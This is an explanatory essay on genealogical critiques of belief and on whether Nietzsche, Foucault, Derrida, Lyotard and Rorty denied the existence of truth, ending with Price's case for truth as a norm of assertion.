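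Srinivasan calls this "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth. A process is indifferent if we have no independent reason to think it tends to produce true beliefs about the subject. In the terms of the painkiller example, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A genealogy threatens a belief if such a process produced the belief and the believer has no better support for it.

A genealogy vindicates a belief when the process that produced the belief tends to lead to true beliefs. For example, someone in a lecture hall usually believes that it is a lecture hall because they can see it. Klement describes being sure, before the 2004 Olympics, that they would be in Athens, without remembering where he had learned this. He knew he was unlikely to have formed such a belief at random, so he could infer that he had probably read it somewhere reliable and that it was probably true. Genealogies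 can also vindicate political arrangements. John Locke and Thomas Hobbes tried to justify the kinds of government they favored by telling stories about how the state emerged.

Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) takes its title from the usual form of the accusation. White begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes it because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. This memory is part of the cause of his belief, but it is also a decent reason for it. The word "just" implies that none of the causes was a good reason, so an accuser has to show more than that the belief had causes. If White had also been hoping for a boy, pointing this out would not remove the evidence of the name.

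Srinivasan and White both doubt that any general principle shows that beliefs whose origins are indifferent to truth aren't knowledge. One candidate is that people don't know something if they would have believed it even if it were false. That fits the paid researcher, but it also rules out much of what we ordinarily think we know. If I were a brain in a vat, fed illusions by a computer, I would still believe that I was not. So by this principle I don't know that I am not one, and if I don't know that, I arguably don't know that I have hands either.

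A more promising principle, which philosophers call safety, requires only that the method behind a belief could not *easily* have led to error. It also covers truths that could not have been false. Srinivasan gives the example of someone bad at arithmetic who guesses that 236 plus 582 is 818. The guess is right, but the same method could easily have produced a wrong answer, so the person doesn't know that the sum is 818.

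To apply this test, we have to say what method the person used, and the two sides may describe it differently. Srinivasan imagines a critic who says that she is a feminist only because of leftist indoctrination, and that with a different education she would have believed something else. The critic takes her method to be believing whatever she is taught. She answers that her method is to reflect on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory, and that her opponents use a worse method. The critic will say that this answer assumes feminism is true, but the critic's own description assumes that feminist reflection is not a way to find anything out.

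The painkiller calculation depends on the same kind of information. We can estimate how often a researcher endorses drugs that don't work, because we can identify those drugs in trials. To estimate how often an upbringing produces false moral beliefs, we would first have to know which moral beliefs are false. White's and Srinivasan's pessimism is therefore much more convincing about genealogies of morality, religion or philosophy as a whole than about ordinary cases of bias.

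A genealogy that fails to refute a belief can still make the belief uncomfortable to hold. Anyone who keeps it has to think that their own history happened to put them in touch with the truth, while other people's histories did not. Srinivasan calls this genealogical luck. Sometimes it is easy to accept. William Paley, who argued that living things must have had a designer, died four years before Charles Darwin was born. We were luckier, and it is reasonable to think that Darwin's evidence would have changed Paley's mind. A Christian has much less reason to expect that more evidence would convert a sincere and intelligent Hindu, who can say the same about the Christian. Srinivasan thinks that people can still justifiably believe themselves lucky in such cases, but they will have no argument for it that doesn't already assume they are right.

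### Does unmasking apply to the unmasker?

People who expose the origins of others' beliefs have upbringings, careers and political sympathies too, so their method seems to discredit their own beliefs. Srinivasan develops this objection by examining five arguments for distrusting philosophical judgments because of their origins. She finds that each relies on a disputed premise about what knowledge or justification requires. People's views on such premises also depend on their training. The safety principle, for instance, is much more popular among philosophers who trained recently at Oxford. If such origins discredit a judgment, they also discredit these arguments' premises.

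This charge differs from the familiar one that relativism contradicts itself. Srinivasan allows that the sceptic's conclusion could be true, but the sceptic cannot give anyone a reason to believe it.

Some critics accept the objection, as Mannheim did. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus offers a more thorough way to accept it. On Srinivasan's account, a sceptic like Sextus asserts nothing, and borrows opponents' premises to show that their own standards undermine them. Srinivasan takes this strategy seriously because the opponents may really hold those premises. But it doesn't help a critic who wants to say that one particular belief serves landlords, because if every belief is equally suspect, the critic's accusation is too. If readers think the accuser would have alleged bias whether or not there was any, the accusation should barely change their trust in the original source.

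Bernard Williams accepted that all outlooks have contingent histories but denied that this should worry us. He thought it would disappoint us only if we imagined ourselves choosing among all possible outlooks from outside, and nobody is in that position. Srinivasan agrees that we have to start from where we are, but not that we have to end there. If we did, an observation about human limits would become a defense of whatever people already believe.

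Other critics exempt some group from suspicion, as Mannheim did with his "floating" intellectuals. Srinivasan is sympathetic to a more political version, in which workers can see exploitation where capitalists see free exchange, and Black women know things about a racist and sexist society that others tend to miss. She is much more troubled when people use their belief that history favored them to justify spreading democracy by force.

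Part of this is plausible, because people who live under an arrangement, like the hotel cleaner, often have evidence about it that others lack. But then the reason to trust them is their evidence, which we can ask to see. Workers also have an interest in believing that their employers exploit them, so having better evidence on one point doesn't make anyone immune to bias. Srinivasan's contrast with those who export their values by force shows that some claims to special insight do more harm than others, but this moral difference is not evidence of which claims are true.

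The best reply is to look for independent checks, although this also has limits. Srinivasan discusses critics of philosophy who defend their premises by appealing to good scientific practice. She answers that science may support the general idea that reliable methods matter, but that nobody has tested the detailed premises about knowledge that these critics need. She also notes that scientists must use their senses even when testing the senses.

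No check is free of every assumption, but it is usually enough that a check doesn't share the particular fault we suspect. For example, suppose a rival company that wants the painkiller to fail would endorse it 60% of the time if it worked and only 2% of the time if it didn't. Its endorsement would raise a reader's confidence that the drug works from 50% to about 97%. The rival is as self-interested as the manufacturer, but it has the opposite interest. Similarly, the Johns Hopkins researchers shared the old picture of sperm, but their measurements still corrected it.

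Checks like these are hard to find in ethics, and people may have to do without them. Srinivasan imagines someone learning that a friend, Robert, whose judgment has always seemed as good as their own, thinks homosexuality is immoral. Discussion does not settle the disagreement, and the two still agree about everything else. She finds it plausible that the person should conclude Robert's judgment is impaired on this question, even though the only reason to think so is that homosexuality is not immoral. A critic who wants to forbid this kind of reasoning needs to explain why it seems acceptable here. The reasoning is risky, though, because Robert could use it to conclude that his friend's judgment is impaired.

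### Criticism that is not about truth

Some genealogies aim instead to show what a way of talking does. The historian Samuel Moyn argues that talk of human rights has helped to legitimize Western intervention in former colonies, and that it has allowed inequality to grow because it concerns only whether people have enough. John Tasioulas objects that this confuses human rights with people's imperfect attempts to honor them. Srinivasan thinks this objection misses the point, because she reads Moyn as making a claim about the effects of rights talk. The talk could have these effects even if people had all the rights that the declarations list.

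Brian Epstein, in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, concedes that many genealogical arguments commit the genetic fallacy, but thinks it is wrong to assume that a claim deserves criticism only if it is false. He turns to the criticism of concepts instead. On Srinivasan's reading, Nietzsche and Foucault were also more interested in what our ideas do than in whether they are true. A critic who infers nothing about truth from origins does not commit the genetic fallacy, but still has to show that the ideas have the effects attributed to them.

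## What did Nietzsche, Foucault, Derrida and Lyotard say about truth?

Nietzsche, Foucault, Derrida and Lyotard all wrote directly about truth, and critics can quote each of them as denying that truth exists. Defenders can quote other passages from their work, sometimes from the same page, that are hard to reconcile with that denial.

### Nietzsche

Nietzsche makes the most extreme statement in his 1873 essay *On Truth and Lie in an Extra-Moral Sense*. He writes that truth is "a mobile army of metaphors" and that "truths are illusions" that people have forgotten are illusions.

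Nietzsche argues that when we touch a stone, it stimulates a nerve. We turn the stimulus into an image, and then turn the image into a sound, the word "hard". He calls each of these steps a metaphor because it carries something over into a completely different medium, and he sees no reason to expect the word to resemble whatever stimulated the nerve. He compares us to a deaf man who looks at the patterns a vibrating string makes in sand and concludes that he now knows what other people mean by "sound".

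Nietzsche argues that concepts take us further from things. No two leaves are exactly alike, so we can form the concept "leaf" only by ignoring their differences. He also considers our classifications arbitrary. The German word for a snake, *Schlange*, refers only to its twisting and would fit a worm equally well. He adds that if words adequately expressed things, there would not be so many languages.

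Most of these examples show only that language is selective. Calling two things leaves doesn't imply that they are exactly alike, and naming snakes for their twisting says nothing false about them. German and English speakers can both truthfully say that snow is white, using different words. To conclude that truths are illusions, Nietzsche needs a further premise, that a true statement would have to match the "thing in itself", Immanuel Kant's term for a thing as it is apart from anyone's way of perceiving or thinking about it. Nietzsche accepts this premise, since he says that the thing in itself is what "pure truth" would be.

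Even here, Nietzsche counts tautologies as true, though he calls them empty shells. If he defines "mammal", inspects a camel and declares it a mammal, he has "indeed brought a truth to light", though one of limited value. More importantly, after arguing that the contrast between individual and species comes from us, he warns against claiming that it doesn't correspond to the essence of things, because that claim would be dogmatic and as impossible to prove as its opposite. By the same standard, he could not prove that our truths are illusions, only that nobody can show otherwise.

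Clark (1991), in *Nietzsche on Truth and Philosophy*, argues that he later gave up the denial altogether. In the chapter *Language and truth* she points out that Nietzsche chose not to publish the essay, although it is the main source of the common belief that he proved there are no truths, or none that humans can reach. Hussain (2004), in *Nietzsche's Positivism*, sets out her reconstruction of its argument:

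1. A claim is true only if it corresponds to things in themselves.
2. Our language is only about our own representations, the way things appear to us.
3. So our claims cannot correspond to things in themselves, and therefore cannot be true.

Nietzsche later decided that the idea of a thing in itself was contradictory. If there is no such thing, our claims cannot be false for failing to match it, and the argument no longer works. In the chapter *The development of Nietzsche's later position on truth*, Clark argues that this best explains why Nietzsche's last six books, beginning with *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), no longer contain the thesis that human knowledge falsifies reality. His attitude had begun to change much earlier, in *Human, All Too Human* (1878), where he calls it the mark of a higher culture to value "the little unpretentious truths" of scientific method above the dazzling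 errors of metaphysics and art.

*The Gay Science* and *Beyond Good and Evil* pose a difficulty because they reject the thing in itself but still claim that we falsify reality. Clark's explanation is that Nietzsche at this stage identified reality with a chaos of sensations, which the brain organizes. Our idea of a desk, for example, includes a lasting thing that has properties, but nothing in the sensations corresponds to that. In section 15 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, however, Nietzsche argues that sense organs must be real objects if they are to cause anything. Clark thinks he realized there that a theory about brains can't show that only sensations are real.

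Hussain finds this hard to believe, because on Clark's own account Nietzsche was still using the discredited argument in sections 4 and 11 of the same book. Nietzsche would also have known the problem from reading the philosopher Friedrich Lange. Hussain suggests instead that Nietzsche's view resembled that of the physicist Ernst Mach, who thought the world consists of elements, such as colors and sounds, that are in themselves neither mental nor physical. Someone with this view can trust the senses, admire science and do without things in themselves, and still think talk of lasting objects and causes falsifies what is there. Hussain also notes that many of Nietzsche's late books are about other subjects, so the thesis's absence from them proves little, and that it recurs in his notebooks, apparently to the end.

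Both readings have drawbacks. Clark has to explain away some late passages, and Hussain's reading implies that, for Nietzsche, there is strictly speaking no desk. But both interpreters accept that Nietzsche relied on evidence from the senses, and Hussain grants that Nietzsche's attacks on Christianity and morality seem to rest on empirical truths. Laderoute (2013), in *Between Modern and Postmodern*, calls Clark's reading "modern" and contrasts it with a "postmodern" one, whose best-known supporters include Derrida.

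### Foucault

In the interview *Truth and Power* (1977), which ends with the words "Hence the importance of Nietzsche", Foucault says that "truth is a thing of this world" and that people produce it only under many kinds of constraint. Each society, he says, has its own "regime of truth", which includes the types of statement it accepts as true, its techniques for telling true statements from false ones, and the people with the standing to say what counts as true. He proposes understanding truth as "a system of ordered procedures" for producing, regulating and circulating statements.

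This would fail as a definition of the ordinary word "true". For decades medical schools taught that stress and stomach acid caused most ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found in the 1980s that a bacterium was usually responsible. The stress theory was therefore wrong in 1970, even though the accepted procedures of medicine certified it.

Foucault can agree, because on the previous page he says that by "truth" he means the rules by which people separate the true from the false and attach power to what they call true, not "the ensemble of truths which are to be discovered and accepted". This leaves room for truths to be discovered. He also puts the word in quotation marks and offers his propositions as suggestions for others to test. But giving "truth" a new meaning invites confusion, and Nicholas Shackel criticizes this ambiguity, among other things, in his attack on Foucault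 and Lyotard.

Elsewhere in the interview, Foucault himself appeals to discovered truths. He says that eighteenth-century manuals for parents are full of discussions of children's sexuality, a subject many people believed respectable society had refused to mention until Freud. He thinks these discussions convinced parents that they had to keep watch over their children's bodies, so he uses them as an example of power producing something rather than forbidding it. The example works only if the manuals really contain such discussions.

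It is harder to explain Foucault's remark that he wants to see how "effects of truth" arise within discourses that are in themselves "neither true nor false". He is saying why he avoids the word "ideology", which suggests a contrast with somebody else's truth. But he also seems to say that the question of whether these discourses are true has no answer. This goes further than leaving the question open, as a historian can do by studying how psychiatrists came to be believed without deciding whether they were right.

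Lorenzini and Tiisala (2023), in *The architectonic of Foucault's critique*, reject two common readings of Foucault. On the reading they call eliminativist, he wanted to remove the concern for truth from ethics and criticism. Ian Hacking, for instance, credits him with suggesting that we separate how we live from our claims to know the truth about desire, vitamins or society. On the reductionist reading, Foucault held that power relations determine whether a claim is true. Lorenzini and Tiisala think that sympathetic readers who hold the eliminativist view have unintentionally encouraged critics to accuse Foucault of reductionism and relativism.

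They argue against the reductionists that if truth simply were power, a "politics of truth" would have nothing distinctive to study. Foucault said much the same about power and knowledge: "If they were identical, I would not have to study them". But someone could hold that power determines what is true without holding that truth and power are identical, just as votes determine who wins an election though votes and winning are different things.

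Their case against the eliminativists is stronger. In a 1978 lecture, *What Is Critique?*, Foucault said that a critic can question truth about its effects of power and question power about its discourses of truth. Lorenzini and Tiisala illustrate each movement with a kind of truth-telling. The first is avowal, in which people sincerely state truths about themselves. A patient who describes his desires to a psychiatrist may come away with an identity, such as "abnormal", by which other people then govern him. The critic questions what truth-telling does to the patient. The second is *parrhesia*, the Greek word for frank speech that puts the speaker at risk, where telling the truth is itself a way of criticizing the powerful.

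In *Discourse and Truth*, six lectures given at Berkeley, Foucault (1983) discussed parrhesia, or telling the truth at personal risk. A grammar teacher may tell children the truth, but does not practise parrhesia because he takes no risk in doing so. Plato did practise it when he confronted Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, who could have had him killed. Foucault stresses that the speaker's opinion is not only sincere but "is also the truth". If truth were whatever the powerful certify, nobody who contradicted a tyrant could be telling the truth.

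But Foucault was describing what the Greeks thought. They took courage and other moral qualities as proof that a speaker had access to the truth, an idea he says no longer seems possible in our way of thinking about knowledge. He also told his audience that his subject was truth-telling as an activity, not the problem of truth. The published text is a listener's edited notes, which Foucault never corrected. The lectures show that he could distinguish truth from what the powerful accept, but they don't give his theory of truth.

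Foucault answered people who thought he denied the existence of madness and crime. He said that studying how they became problems is "not a way of denying the reality of such phenomena". He wanted to know why people had grouped very different things together and treated them all as "mental illness". But he would not say that what doctors call schizophrenia corresponds to something real.

Lorenzini and Tiisala clarify this position with a distinction from David Owen, who describes two ways in which people can be captive to their own thinking. In *ideological* captivity, they hold false beliefs. In *aspectival* captivity, they can see a subject in only one way, which limits what they can consider as true or false. Suppose a school uses a test to sort its pupils into gifted and ordinary. Everything the parents believe about which children are gifted could be true by that test, yet none of them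 can think about a child's abilities without asking which group the child belongs to. Owen thinks that Foucault wrote genealogies to free people from aspectival captivity by enabling them to think differently, even if none of their beliefs were false.

On this reading, Foucault's regimes of truth resemble Bernard Williams's forms of life. People outside the school may lack the concept "gifted", but whether Maya passed the test is not relative to anyone's outlook. Deere's encyclopedia entry *Truth* attributes a stronger view to Foucault. It says he displaced the correspondence theory, because the objects that statements are supposed to match do not exist ready-made. On Deere's account, institutions and practices produced madness as an object of knowledge, and truth is "productive of and produced by reality". This looks like fact constructionism, but only about some facts. Deere adds that Foucault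 was interested specifically in sciences of the human subject, and did not claim that the psychiatry of mental illness was false or its object an illusion.

The philosopher Charles Taylor made the best-known objection in *Foucault on Freedom and Truth* (1984), arguing that Foucault needs a notion of truth that he has disowned. According to Taylor, power in the sense that interests Foucault constrains people, often with the help of illusions. But an illusion must hide some truth from them, and learning this truth could help to free them. Foucault seems to rule this out, since he calls emancipating truth from every system of power a chimera. Taylor took him to mean that truth is relative to a regime, so that anyone who attacks one regime in the name of truth is only speaking for another. Jürgen Habermas raised a related charge of performative contradiction.

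If Lorenzini and Tiisala are right, Foucault never rejected truth. His remark about the chimera need not be read as denying truth either. A drug trial requires money, licences and doctors whom patients will obey, so nobody can run one outside all relations of power, but the drug still either works or doesn't. In the same sentence as the chimera remark, in *Truth and Power*, Foucault says the aim should be to detach the power of truth from the forms of domination within which it now operates.

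Taylor's objection is harder to answer when it is about freedom rather than truth. If Maya's parents learn to see children differently, we can still ask whether the new view is better, since being new does not make it better. Owen's distinction explains how Foucault could criticize a way of thinking without calling it false, but not why anyone should prefer the alternative.

### Derrida

Derrida's most notorious sentence, from *Of Grammatology* (1967), is *il n'y a pas de hors-texte*, usually translated as "there is nothing outside the text" but more literally "there is no outside-text". In printing, an *hors-texte* is an illustration inserted separately from a book's numbered pages. Derrida was discussing Rousseau's *Confessions*, and he added that behind what we take to be Rousseau's text, in the real lives of the people in it, there had never been anything but writing. Readers understandably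 thought he was denying that a world existed outside language.

Derrida (1988) responded to this reading in the afterword to *Limited Inc*, where he answers written questions from the literary scholar Gerald Graff. By "text", he says, he means all the structures that people call real, economic, historical or institutional, "in short: all possible referents". A referent is what a word or sentence is about. He meant that we can refer to real things only in an experience that already involves interpretation, not that referents are "suspended, denied, or enclosed in a book". The American philosopher John Searle, who had been arguing with Derrida since 1977, complained in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that Derrida had apparently taken back the exciting claim and kept only the banality that everything exists in some context.

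In the afterword's main passage on truth, Derrida answers an objection he had often heard, that deconstructionists cannot complain of being misread if they believe in neither truth nor stable meanings. He replies that this account of the deconstructionist is "false (that's right: false, not true)". He adds that the value of truth is "never contested or destroyed" in his writings, "but only reinscribed" in larger and more complicated contexts. He insists that there is a right track in reading and that Searle was not on it. For example, Searle had missed a parody of a title by Descartes.

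Derrida does not define "reinscribed", but an example suggests what he could mean. A landlord advertises a flat with three bedrooms, and a visitor finds only two. The advertisement is false, but its falsity depends on what counts as a bedroom, which in some places means a room with a window and a minimum floor area. Somebody chose those rules, and landlords and tenants may have fought over them. Describing the rules and their history puts the word "false" into a larger context of conventions, institutions and power. The landlord still can't use that history to show that the flat has three bedrooms.

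This fits Derrida's view that interpreting Rousseau requires knowing French, Rousseau's works and the literary conventions of the period. Without that competence, one could say "just anything at all", which Derrida says he never accepted. Critics most often called him a relativist, but he writes that deconstruction "should never lead either to relativism or to any sort of indeterminism".

Derrida still denies that anything guarantees our interpretations absolutely. The norms of basic intelligibility are very stable, but they have a history and depend on institutions. No context is completely closed, so misunderstanding is always possible. In *Signature Event Context*, a 1971 lecture reprinted in the same book, he had said that nobody can determine a context absolutely, and had then rephrased this to say that its determination can never be "entirely certain". In these passages he is rejecting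 certainty, or at least a final authority that could provide it.

Graff also asked how this fitted with Derrida's writing on apartheid, which Derrida had called a "massively present reality" that no historian could seriously question. Derrida answered that there was no conflict, because the context of that debate was stable enough to connect words with things and to distinguish truth from falsehood, so he could accuse his opponents of errors and even of dishonesty. He said he had never denied "that there are and that there should be truth, reference, and stable contexts", but had asked how such things are possible.

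Derrida also says that his questioning of truth no longer belongs simply to the order of truth, and that its own "truth", in quotation marks, is of a different kind from the truth it questions. He concedes that in practice it must largely obey the ordinary rules of proof. If his claims about context are true in the ordinary sense, it is unclear what other kind of truth they need. He also writes that all reality "has the structure of a differential trace", which means roughly that a thing is what it is only through its relations to and differences from other things. That is a claim about what the world is like, and it doesn't follow from the fact that people interpret what they see.

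Caputo (2003) defends Derrida in *There Are No Truths, Only Texts*, denying that Derrida was an anti-realist. He argues that the slogan in the title is false if "texts" means books and articles, and makes no sense if the word is used in Derrida's wider sense, because telling truths from untruths is one of the things people do within texts. He explains the difference with an example from Derrida, in which the writer Hélène Cixous had laser surgery for severe short-sightedness and wrote about it. The operation was outside discourse, because it happened to her body and not in a poem, but it was not outside the text, because it had its meaning within the French language, medical science and her own work.

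Caputo also discusses Christopher Norris, who defended Derrida as a "transcendental realist". Derrida said the description made him smile but accepted it up to a point, adding that he had always criticized philosophy in the name of the real. By "the real" he meant an event that nobody could foresee and that resists our attempts to master it. A realist about mountains means something much more ordinary, that they would be there whatever anyone thought, so the agreement between Derrida and the realists is partly verbal.

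Caputo thinks that deconstruction is, in one sense, "without truth". When someone confesses to a wrong, for example, everybody may already know the facts, and what matters is that the guilty person owns up to them. Caputo concludes that Derrida cared more about justice and love than about truth. That is a view about what is most important, and the confession would still be pointless if nobody had done anything wrong.

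### Lyotard

Lyotard wrote *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), a report on knowledge, for the universities council of the Quebec government. In it he defined the postmodern, "simplifying to the extreme", as "incredulity toward metanarratives". He does not mention truth in this definition, which is his best-known remark. A metanarrative is a large story that explains why a practice such as science deserves its authority. Lyotard discusses two. In one, science frees humanity from ignorance and oppression. In the other, which he associates with the founding of the University of Berlin, each branch of research contributes to a single, growing system of knowledge.

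A chemist can test whether water boils at 100 degrees, but no similar test can show whether people should accept only statements that pass such tests, or whether governments should pay for the laboratories. Lyotard called the search for answers to such questions *legitimation*. He argued that scientists had relied on these stories for answers, although they did not count stories as knowledge, and that people had largely stopped believing them. Someone who doesn't believe the stories can still be quite sure about the boiling point of water.

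Other passages sound more radical. Lyotard describes science and storytelling as different "language games", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term, and says that we cannot judge the validity of either by the criteria of the other. He also observes that proof has come to require expensive equipment, so that "whoever is wealthiest has the best chance of being right". A rich observatory, for example, has a better chance of being right about the number of Saturn's moons because it can buy a better telescope, but the telescope doesn't change how many moons there are. Lyotard's remark therefore doesn't imply that money makes statements true, although it can be read as saying so.

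Lyotard complained that students and governments no longer asked whether a piece of knowledge was true, but what use it was. This complaint makes sense only if truth and usefulness are different. He also said that science accepts statements according to whether they are true, and requires scientists to supply evidence for their statements and let others try to refute them.

Lyotard's claim about language games is closer to equal validity. If a storyteller says that a god made the mountain, and says it to bind a community together, a geologist has no reason to object. If the storyteller means that the mountain is six thousand years old, the two contradict each other, and saying that they play different games doesn't remove the contradiction. Lyotard treats traditional stories as mixtures of description, instruction and other things, so it is often unclear which case he has in mind.

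*The Differend* (1983) provides better evidence of how Lyotard thought about truth. It opens with Robert Faurisson, a Holocaust denier who demanded an eyewitness to a gas chamber in operation. Faurisson would accept only a victim as a witness, and the victims were dead. Lyotard uses the case to show how someone can suffer a wrong and also lose the means to prove it. This is possible only if the wrong happened regardless of what the tribunal will accept as proof, so the example sharply separates truth from justification. Yet in the same book he describes reality as the result of carrying out agreed procedures for establishing it. If he meant this literally, a murder that no agreed procedure could establish would not be real, and his own example would make no sense.

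### Where the four authors stand

The table places each author nearest to one of the five claims and lists the main evidence against that placement.

| Author | Nearest claim | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nietzsche in 1873 | Truth denial, with exceptions for tautologies and definitions | He calls it dogmatic to say that a contrast we draw fails to match the essence of things. |
| Nietzsche in his last books | Nothing stronger than fallibilism, according to Clark | Hussain finds that he still thought talk of lasting objects and causes falsifies reality. |
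| Foucault | Justification relativism, with fact constructionism about categories such as mental illness | He cites historical evidence as though it should convince anybody. |
| Derrida | A mild justification relativism | He rejects relativism by name and makes a general claim about the structure of reality. |
| Lyotard | Justification relativism | In *The Differend* he sometimes makes reality itself depend on procedures. |

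Only the young Nietzsche comes close to saying that no statement is true, in an essay he left unpublished. But the other three question more than certainty. Someone who doubts only certainty can still believe that there is one correct set of standards of evidence, which people apply imperfectly. Foucault ties the rules for separating true from false to particular societies, Derrida thinks that even the norms of intelligibility depend on relations of power that can change, and Lyotard finds no criteria for judging between science and storytelling.

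Justification relativism is still an approximate label for them, because none of the three set out to give a theory of evidence. Lyotard comes nearest to Boghossian's version, which holds that no system of standards is more correct than another, when he says that neither science nor storytelling can be judged by the other's standards. Derrida, by contrast, thinks some readings are better than others, and describes the rules of competence by which readers can tell. But he doesn't think anything outside every context guarantees those rules.

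## Is there anything to aim at beyond justification?

Richard Rorty trained in analytic philosophy and argued in its terms, so his view of truth is easier to pin down than Foucault's or Derrida's. He thought inquirers can aim only at beliefs they can justify to other people. He called himself a pragmatist, after the American tradition of Peirce, William James and John Dewey, who explained ideas by the difference they make to what people do.

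Rorty accepted that some statements are true. In the introduction to *Consequences of pragmatism* (1982), he writes that "truth" is just the name of a property that all true statements share. His examples include "It rained yesterday", "2 plus 2 is 4" and "Love is better than hate". Like deflationists, he doubted that there was much to say about what these statements have in common.

Rorty sounds more radical in *The contingency of language*, an essay in the London Review of Books, where he says that the world is out there but truth is not. He means that only descriptions can be true or false, and that people make the descriptions. He adds that most things in space and time have causes that do not include human mental states. Mountains would still have existed if there had never been any people, but there would have been no sentence "There are mountains" to be true.

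### Three uses of "true"

Rorty thought he could explain everything people do with the word "true" by describing three uses of it. *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005), which criticizes him from a position close to his own, describes them. The endorsing use is the one that deflationists value, as in "What Grandma told you about saving money is true". The disquotational use connects a sentence with what it is about, as in Tarski's example, "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". This use need not endorse anything, since a farmer can say "It will be a lean winter if the fortune-teller's predictions are true" while thinking the fortune-teller is a fraud. The third use is cautionary, as in "Your belief is perfectly justified, but perhaps not true".

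Rorty denied that "true" also has an explanatory use. People say that a man found the right house because his belief about its location was true. Rorty called this a promissory note for an explanation, and thought the real explanation would give the details, such as that the man believed the house was on Mill Lane. The explanation must also include the fact that the house *was* on Mill Lane, which Rorty's version leaves out. But that is a fact about the house, so he was right that the word "true" adds nothing to the explanation.

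### Why Rorty thought truth was not a goal

In *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?*, first published in 1995, Rorty starts from the pragmatist principle that a distinction matters to philosophy only if it matters to practice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If I doubt that one of my beliefs is true, all I can do is look for reasons for and against it.
2. Looking for such reasons is the same thing as checking whether the belief is justified.
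3. So trying to have true beliefs and trying to have justified ones are, in practice, one activity.
4. So truth is not a goal in addition to justification.

Rorty compares people who think they aim at truth as well as justification to an ancient archer who tries both to hit the target and to please the goddess Diana. The archer believes she has two goals, but there is no Diana, so all the archer can try to do is hit the target.

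*Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* points out that the argument needs more than the fact that the activity is the same. Suppose that Diana did exist, and that only bull's-eyes pleased her. The archer would practise exactly as before, but she would now have two real goals, hitting the bull's-eye and pleasing Diana. To get from the third step to the fourth, Rorty therefore also needs the deflationist idea that truth is not a substantial property for anyone to pursue. That leaves only justification, which he thought was always relative to an audience, even in Galileo's dispute with Cardinal Bellarmine. A belief is justified to a group of people if it meets their standards for acceptable belief.

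The comparison with Diana is misleading, because a deflationist can still say what it is to aim at truth. If Ana wants a true belief about whether there is milk, by the equivalence schema she wants to believe that there is milk only if there is milk. Whether she achieves this depends on what is in the carton, not on what her neighbours would accept as evidence, and the aim doesn't require truth to have a hidden nature.

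It also doesn't matter much that Ana can check her belief only by finding reasons for it. A woman may write a will so that her grandchildren will have enough to live on after she dies. She will never find out whether they do, and she can only draft the will carefully, but her goal is still their welfare. In *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, Olsson also argues that truth can be a goal of inquiry, using a general theory of how people rationally set goals. Aiming at truth and aiming at justification differ most on a correspondence theory of truth. As the philosopher Tom Kaspers notes, that theory implies that a belief could be untrue even if nothing would ever defeat the support for it.

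The two aims also differ in practice. *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* gives an example with Homer and Marge from *The Simpsons*, in which Homer believes that their son Bart has been arrested. To find out whether his belief is justified, Marge has to ask about Homer, for instance whether he has ignored any evidence, but to find out whether it is true, she has to ask about Bart.

Rorty limited his claim to the question of what I should believe now, so he could set this example aside. When Marge wonders about one of her own beliefs, she can't check the facts about Bart without relying on evidence. But even here, the two aims can lead her to act differently. If the people around her already agree with her, she has nothing more to do if she wants only to satisfy them, but she may still have a reason to ring the police station if she wants to be right about Bart.

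### Justified, but perhaps not true

Rorty's cautionary use of "true" depends on a difference between truth and justification. If they were the same, it would make no sense to warn Ana that her belief is justified but perhaps not true. According to Knowles (2026), Rorty thought it futile to reduce truth to justification, but still denied that truth was a norm or goal of inquiry.

He explained the caution by saying that there may one day be a better audience, to whom we could not justify a belief that we can justify to people now. He denied that there could be an ideal audience, whose acceptance would guarantee truth, because we can always imagine another that knows more or has thought of alternatives nobody had considered.

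It is hard to say what makes one audience better than another without mentioning truth. Suppose a war destroys every library, and people centuries from now reject the claim that water contains hydrogen. Nobody thinks this possibility is a reason to be cautious about the claim today. Future disagreement worries us only if it might arise because people have discovered something. Rorty describes the better audience as "better-informed", and people are better informed only if what they have learned is mostly true.

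*Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* suggests a simpler reading, in which the cautionary use is a case of the disquotational one. "Ana's belief is justified, but perhaps not true" then means that her belief is justified, but there may be no milk. This should suit a deflationist, since it needs no theory of truth. It doesn't suit Rorty's larger purpose, because it makes the warning about whether there is milk in the fridge rather than about other people.

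### Price's third norm

Huw Price shares much of Rorty's outlook. He doubts that there is any useful general relation between words and the world that we could identify with truth. But he disagreed with Rorty about what the concept of truth does. In July 1999 he presented the first version of "Truth as Convenient Friction" at a workshop in Australia that Rorty attended. He accepted Rorty's test, that a distinction has to make a difference to practice, and argued that the distinction between truth and justification passes it. Price looks back on their argument in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (2026).

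Price distinguishes three norms for making assertions. By the norm of sincerity, people should not assert what they don't believe. By the norm of justification, which he calls "warranted assertibility", they should not assert something without adequate grounds. By the norm of truth, an assertion is at fault if things are not as the speaker says, however sincere and careful the speaker was.

Suppose Ana says there is milk, and her flatmate, who drank it, says there isn't. Both are sincere and have good grounds, so neither has broken either of the first two norms. Yet they will both assume that one of them is mistaken, and the disagreement gives them a reason to compare what they know.

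Price then imagines a community, the Mo'ans, who have only the first two norms. They use language to voice their opinions, in what he calls "merely opinionated assertions", or MOAs. English speakers can do something similar by saying "My own opinion is that there is milk" and "Mine is that there isn't". A Mo'an can criticize another for lying or for speaking without grounds. If neither has done so, they have no more need to settle a difference of opinion than a difference in favorite colors. Price concludes that the third norm, truth, makes an enormous difference to behavior because it "makes our individual opinions engage with one another".

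The Mo'ans might still have practical reasons to agree, since two people who want to cook together need a single plan. But agreement is not enough for that. If Ana persuades her flatmate that there is milk when there is none, they will agree but still have no milk for the porridge.

Replying in comments he sent Price in 2005, Rorty doubted that anyone could tell a plausible story about such a community. If the Mo'ans never tried to correct each other, he saw no reason why a linguist working out their language from scratch, just by watching them, should take their noises for assertions. Appealing to Ludwig Wittgenstein, Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom, he argued that language cannot develop far until people cooperate on shared projects. He also argued that people can't justify a belief by their own standards unless they know what it is to justify one by the standards of others. He concluded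 that a group could talk like the Mo'ans only inside a larger culture where people argue properly.

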